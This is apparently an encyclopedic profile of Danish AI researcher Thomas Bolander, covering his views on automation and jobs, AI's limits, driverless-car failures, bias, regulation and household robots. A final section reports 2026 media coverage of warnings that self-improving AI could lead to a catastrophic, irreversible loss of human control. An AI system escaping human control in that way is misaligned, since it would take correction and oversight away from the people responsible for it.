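**Choosing and building systems.** Managers need a general understanding of AI to decide which tasks to automate. They can't go by what people find easy, because machines have different strengths. For example, an AI system may struggle to tell whether a furry lump beside a motorway is a dead animal or a fur coat. People so readily assume from the context that it is an animal that they would recognise a coat only from very close up. Without this understanding, Bolander wrote, organisations would waste money on tasks the technology could not yet handle and overlook easier ones.

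Denmark also needed more people who could build the systems. He called the number of university places in AI "far too low" and pointed out that teaching more students would require more researchers. He traced part of the problem to schools, where most mathematics and science teachers had no training in AI and so found it hard to show pupils why the subjects mattered.

Hospital staff who use a diagnostic program or share a corridor with a robot need to know when to step in, and the systems should help by showing how they reached a judgement. Bolander claimed that two fatal crashes involving Teslas on autopilot, and one involving a self-driving Uber car, could have been avoided if the cars had shown the people inside what they were detecting, which would have revealed the cars' uncertainty. He added that those people would have to be ready to take control. That is demanding, since the safety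 driver in the Uber crash had been looking at a phone.

Bolander's rule of thumb was that the more clearly defined and limited a task is, the easier it is to automate. This is why a chess computer is easier to build than a driverless car. He thought a meaningful conversation was even more open-ended than driving, and that AI had only very limited language and social skills. He therefore expected employers to want these skills more from people. He cited an Australian study of skilled workers and technicians, which found that communication mattered most in the areas where new jobs had appeared.

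His view of language soon became outdated. By 2023 chatbots were holding long conversations with millions of people, while driverless cars still operated in only a few cities. Conversation is an extremely open-ended task, so the chatbots' success fits his rule poorly, although a machine can talk fluently and still misjudge what a person needs.

### Would there still be work?

Bolander was sceptical of forecasts about jobs and compared three of them. Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne had estimated in 2013 that machines might be able to do almost half of American jobs within 20 years. A 2016 OECD report revised their method and put the figure below 10 per cent, with the least educated most at risk. A 2019 study by Mark Muro found that people with bachelor's degrees were the most exposed. Bolander took the disagreement as evidence that such forecasts are hard to get right, though he thought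 Muro's result might fit his own expectation that both AI specialists and people with good general skills would be in demand.

He still considered mass unemployment much less likely than large changes in the work people do. When machines make something cheaper or better, people often buy more of it, which can create jobs. Danish employment reached a record in the third quarter of 2019, although someone who had foreseen today's machines a century earlier would probably have predicted mass unemployment. People had used the technology to get better homes, food, transport and health care, and he saw no limit to how much more of these they would want.

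The weak point in this argument is its assumption that more demand means more work for people. Earlier machines left plenty that only people could do. But if AI could eventually take over any kind of thinking, as Bolander accepted in theory, machines might do the additional work too. His argument is therefore strongest for the period before AI can do that, and he had already said that nobody could predict how long that would be.

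### What Denmark has done since

The commission ended the chapter with five proposals. It wanted continuing education in AI for every kind of job, a "massive investment" in AI research, more university places, and more attention to science and mathematics in schools. It also wanted leaders to involve citizens and employees when they introduce new technology. It named no sums of money, student numbers or deadlines, so it is hard to say what would count as carrying out the proposals.

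Danish universities have since moved in the same direction. The University of Copenhagen appointed the anthropologist Morten Axel Pedersen as vice-rector for AI in August 2026 and is investing 110 million kroner, according to B.T.'s *KU ansætter viceprorektor i kunstig intelligens* (2026). Choosing an anthropologist fits Bolander's wish to connect technical research with the study of people. ITU's *Fem millioner kroner til nyt forskningsprojekt* (2026) describes a project by the IT University of Copenhagen and the University of Southern Denmark to develop new forms of teaching and examination for a world with AI. The Novo Nordisk Foundation is funding the project with five million kroner.

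Neither university initiative cites the 2020 report as its reason, and both came six years later, when chatbots had given universities a separate, pressing reason to act. They also leave out most of what the commission asked the government to do, such as retrain workers.

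## What has he said about AI's abilities, risks and regulation?

In November 2019 Bolander published a popular book, "What does the future look like with artificial intelligence" (title as translated in DTU's *Professor Thomas Bolander turns 50*, 2022). He also lectured that month on AI's opportunities and challenges, and his slides, *Kunstig intelligens* (Bolander, 2019), give a fair picture of what he thought AI could do then.

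He described the AI systems of the day as specialists that each solved a well-defined, limited problem. He said recent progress came more from computing power and data than from new methods with higher cognitive abilities.

He had made both points two years earlier in *Kunstig intelligens* (Bolander, 2017), a lecture subtitled "How long will humans be the smartest?" His reply was "smartest at what?" Machines were already better at complex calculations, chess and some kinds of image recognition, and he expected that list to grow. People were still far better at holding a conversation, putting themselves in someone else's place and learning to solve entirely new problems. He thought commercial successes would come from specialised systems for a long time, and that human-like intelligence was "still far in the future". But he was certain that AI would change daily life at least as much as the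 computer and the internet had.

In both lectures, he quoted a Stanford study that predicted AI would replace tasks rather than whole jobs in the near term, and would also create new kinds of work.

### Why he was cautious

In the 2017 lecture, Bolander blamed past failed predictions about AI on the mistaken inference that a computer that plays good chess must be highly intelligent because people need high intelligence to do so. In 1957 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that machines would, "in a visible future", handle the same range of problems as the human mind. By 1973 the Lighthill report in Britain had concluded that no part of the field had delivered the major impact researchers had promised.

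Bolander cited IBM's Watson, which beat the champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, as an example of how a machine can succeed without thinking as people do. He said Watson was worse than a person at finding a needle in a haystack, but could search millions of haystacks a second.

He thought language was a good example of what such methods missed. He compared the instructions "take the pizza out of the oven and close it" and "take the pizza out of the oven and put it on the table". The word "it" means the oven in the first and the pizza in the second, and a listener needs to know something about ovens and pizzas to tell which.

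He had also tried a chatbot at the Swedish bank SEB. When he asked how to open an account, it asked whether he could identify himself with BankID, a Swedish digital ID. He answered that he was from Denmark, and it replied that it didn't understand what he wanted help with. The bank had programmed an earlier, internal version to cover 15 per cent of enquiries, and that version could handle half of those, or 7.5 per cent of the total.

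In 2019 he showed his audience a different kind of program, OpenAI's language model GPT-2, which predicts the next word in a text. It had produced a New Year speech based on the Danish queen's earlier ones. The speech opens plausibly, with thoughts about what matters in life, but soon turns to a tournament called "Svenskninge", gives a timetable for it, and invites listeners to get in touch if they have questions.

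He did not expect computing power and data alone to fix such failures. In *Sikkerhedsmæssige og etiske aspekter af kunstig intelligens* (Bolander, 2017), a talk on the safety and ethics of AI, he said that more computing power and data would take the field far but would not automatically solve all its problems. In 2019 he pointed to a "third wave" of AI, a term from the American defence research agency DARPA, which would combine learning with logical reasoning and was close to his own research interests. But OpenAI got from GPT-2 to ChatGPT largely by using much more computing power and data, so he seems to have underestimated how much these would improve AI's use of language.

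### Mistakes that matter

In these years he worried mostly about systems that learn. Nobody can guarantee that such a system is free of errors. He told the safety conference that the crucial question was therefore how much harm an error could do. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, can at worst lose a game, while a driverless car can kill someone.

Driverless cars were his main example in that talk. The countries that allowed companies to test them had no laws yet on who was liable for an accident. The cars would also learn fastest if they pooled data from every customer, which raised the question of how to protect privacy. He also contrasted machine learning with verification, in which engineers check that a system meets its specification. This is hard to do for a system that keeps learning from strangers, as Microsoft found in 2016 when Twitter users quickly taught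 its bot Tay to post abuse.

In 2019 Bolander gave a more detailed example, quoting a *Wired* article about a fatal crash in 2018. According to the article, an Uber test car detected a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, 5.6 seconds before it hit her. It classified her as a vehicle, then as "other", and kept changing the classification until it settled on a bicycle. It was still travelling at 43.5 miles an hour when it struck her. Bolander said such failures happen because neural networks struggle with things missing from their training data and understand context poorly. He added that people's perception and decisions are deeply integrated, and that a person who saw an unidentifiable shape ahead would probably brake before working out what it was.

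He was also concerned about bias. In 2017 he wrote that algorithms trained on large amounts of data are never wiser than the data and are often more stupid. If past hiring decisions were biased, an algorithm that learns from them will pick up the bias and often make it worse. But he did not want people to do everything by hand. Facebook's users were posting 300 million pictures a day, and he estimated that checking them all would take 10,000 full-time staff, each checking about one picture a second.

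### Robots that understand people

Bolander's answer to part of this was social intelligence. In *Socialt intelligente robotter* (Bolander, 2019), he wanted robots to have it so that people could interact with them naturally and AI systems could explain themselves in ways people understand and trust.

He wrote about the subject for a wider audience on Videnskab.dk. In a November 2019 article, which the site labelled a book feature, he asked whether robots could acquire social intelligence and how to tackle the problems that come with it. In February 2021 he wrote another article, headlined "The robot colleague of the future must be able to understand what we humans want".

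### What changed by 2024

In a March 2024 interview with DTU, Bolander sounded much less sure than before about where AI's limits lay. He thought its development was "only the beginning" and that people did not really know its limitations. He compared AI to a Swiss Army knife that keeps getting new tools. DTU noted that he had provided feedback on the EU's AI Act.

This was a change from 2017, when he had expected specialised systems to dominate for a long time. The obvious reason was ChatGPT, which he called "too good to ignore". He also mentioned that Queen Margrethe had talked about AI in her last New Year speech. Four years earlier, he had made fun of GPT-2's attempt to write one for her.

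Asked where AI would be in five or ten years, Bolander called the question slightly unfair, because few people had predicted ChatGPT, and those who had might also have predicted many things that never happened. But he expected computers to keep improving as personal assistants that people can deal with on human terms.

Bolander was ambivalent about the companies behind this progress. He thought AI would probably be less advanced, and people might not have discovered its potential, without the money OpenAI, Google and others had spent and their ability to test technology on a large scale. But he wondered whether such companies would work for the common good or make moral compromises for money. He also saw reason to worry that AI was developing too fast for society to adapt, and that laws sometimes lag behind, so a technology does damage before anyone notices.

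He placed some of the responsibility on users too. If AI takes over much of their thinking, they will have to exercise their brains on purpose, just as people who sit at a computer or in a car all day have to exercise their bodies.

### The car without mirrors

Bolander thought that dealing with AI's faults would probably take both legal restrictions and technical fixes. He asked readers to imagine that the first cars had no side or rear-view mirrors, and that drivers kept crashing when they reversed or changed lanes. Lawmakers could ban reversing and changing lanes, or engineers could invent mirrors.

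Banning cars from reversing would make them safer but much less useful, while a mirror removes much of the danger without making the car less useful. The comparison explains why he wanted strict regulation but also wanted developers to "push forward" with new technology.

It leaves out a third option, making mirrors compulsory. Lawmakers have done this with cars, and the AI Act does something similar. It bans a few uses of AI, such as social scoring, but mostly requires companies to make risky systems safer.

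A bigger problem is that everyone can see a car crash, while a biased hiring program, like the one Bolander had warned about in 2017, rejects people one at a time, and each rejection may look normal. Someone has to compare thousands of decisions to find the fault. In the interview he said that if a model acts in a racist or sexist way, "we must pull it back and reassess it". That is sensible, but it only helps once someone has noticed the bias, and a company can't pull back a model that people have already downloaded.

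Engineers also knew what a mirror had to do. It is often unclear what has gone wrong inside an AI system. Søren Hauberg, another DTU professor, made this point in a sponsored article, Computerworld's *AI udvikler sig hurtigere, end vi kan nå at forstå den* (2026). He explained that developers train a model on examples and hope it finds the right patterns, but don't know whether it has. He wanted far more systematic testing before AI takes over central tasks.

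Testing of this kind would fill a gap in the car comparison, which starts after accidents happen. Society can tolerate learning about most faults that way, but not if the first accident is too large to recover from. Such an accident is harder to rule out if, as Bolander himself says, nobody knows AI's limits.

### Household robots

Bolander has been more consistently cautious about robots than about language. In 2024 he thought it might be only a matter of time before a household robot reached the market, but would not say whether it would take five, ten or twenty years. He said robots worked well in limited areas such as Amazon's warehouses, but a home robot would have to cope with the real world, understand people and follow their norms.

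In a Videnskab.dk article of 25 May 2026, Bolander asked whether people would soon be able to buy a humanoid robot that cooks, vacuums, washes up, changes the sheets and goes out for milk. A humanoid had recently completed a half-marathon in China, and developers in Denmark were working on humanoids that could stack supermarket shelves. He found the question hard to answer, partly because it is very difficult to build a robot that can get around flexibly and robustly in the human world.

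He also warned readers not to judge robots by their looks. "Humanoid" only means that a robot resembles a person and can move like one, and the resemblance can be slight. Pepper, which he had used in his false-belief experiments, has moving arms, fingers and a head, but rolls on wheels. Restaurants in Japan and cruise ships have used it, though it shouldn't carry anything much heavier than a table-tennis ball and can't catch one. Among the newer humanoids, he picked out Unitree's G1, a Chinese robot from 2024 that the Danish Technological Institute uses.

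If a humanoid could pick and pack car parts on a production line with 96 per cent success, that would show it could do useful work with its hands outside a laboratory, but this success would not settle the question.

Such a result would be weaker evidence about homes. Factory managers can choose which parts the robot handles and where they are placed, and can keep trained staff nearby. In a home, the things on the floor change every day, and there may be a toddler. Small error rates also add up over a long job. If a robot had a 96 per cent chance of getting each step right and could not correct its mistakes, it would finish a job of 20 independent steps only about 44 per cent of the time. A robot that detects its mistakes and tries again could do much better, so a 96 per cent success rate wouldn't show that household robots are far away either.

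### The extinction debate

In September 2026 Danish media took up the much larger risk of human extinction from AI. *Derfor frygter de, der bygger AI, for menneskehedens fremtid* (Andersson, 2026), in the magazine *Ræson*, reported that Jacob Coxon had resigned from the AI company Anthropic, accusing it and OpenAI of racing towards a self-improving superintelligence and gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, agreed that the danger was real and put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within ten years at more than 10 per cent. He considered the risk from current models low, but worried about a superintelligence that emerges when AI systems improve themselves.

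Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment research at OpenAI, joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation the same week. He warned of a considerable risk that rapid progress would very soon lead to a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control.

Politiken's *Dansk Oxford-forsker* (2026) reported that several experts thought it made more sense to focus on AI's many other dangers than on a future dystopia. The newspaper interviewed Jonathan Rystrøm, a Danish doctoral student at Oxford who studies AI in the public sector.

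No statement by Bolander has come to light on extinction risk or on whether machines could become conscious. The spare slides for his 2017 lecture include one on exponential growth and "the singularity", the idea that technological progress might one day escape human control, but that slide has only a heading. Another deals with two negotiating programs whose English had degenerated into phrases like "balls have zero to me to me to me". Bolander put the newspaper coverage beside the researchers' own explanation, which was simply that training both programs had led them away from human language.

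His other views aren't enough to tell whether he expects AI to kill everyone. His 2017 belief that human-like intelligence was far off might place him with the sceptics, but he stated it before ChatGPT, and by 2024 he was stressing how little anyone knew about AI's limits. He was also concerned about unpredictable systems, but his examples were crashes, abuse and bias, which a person can take seriously without expecting human extinction.
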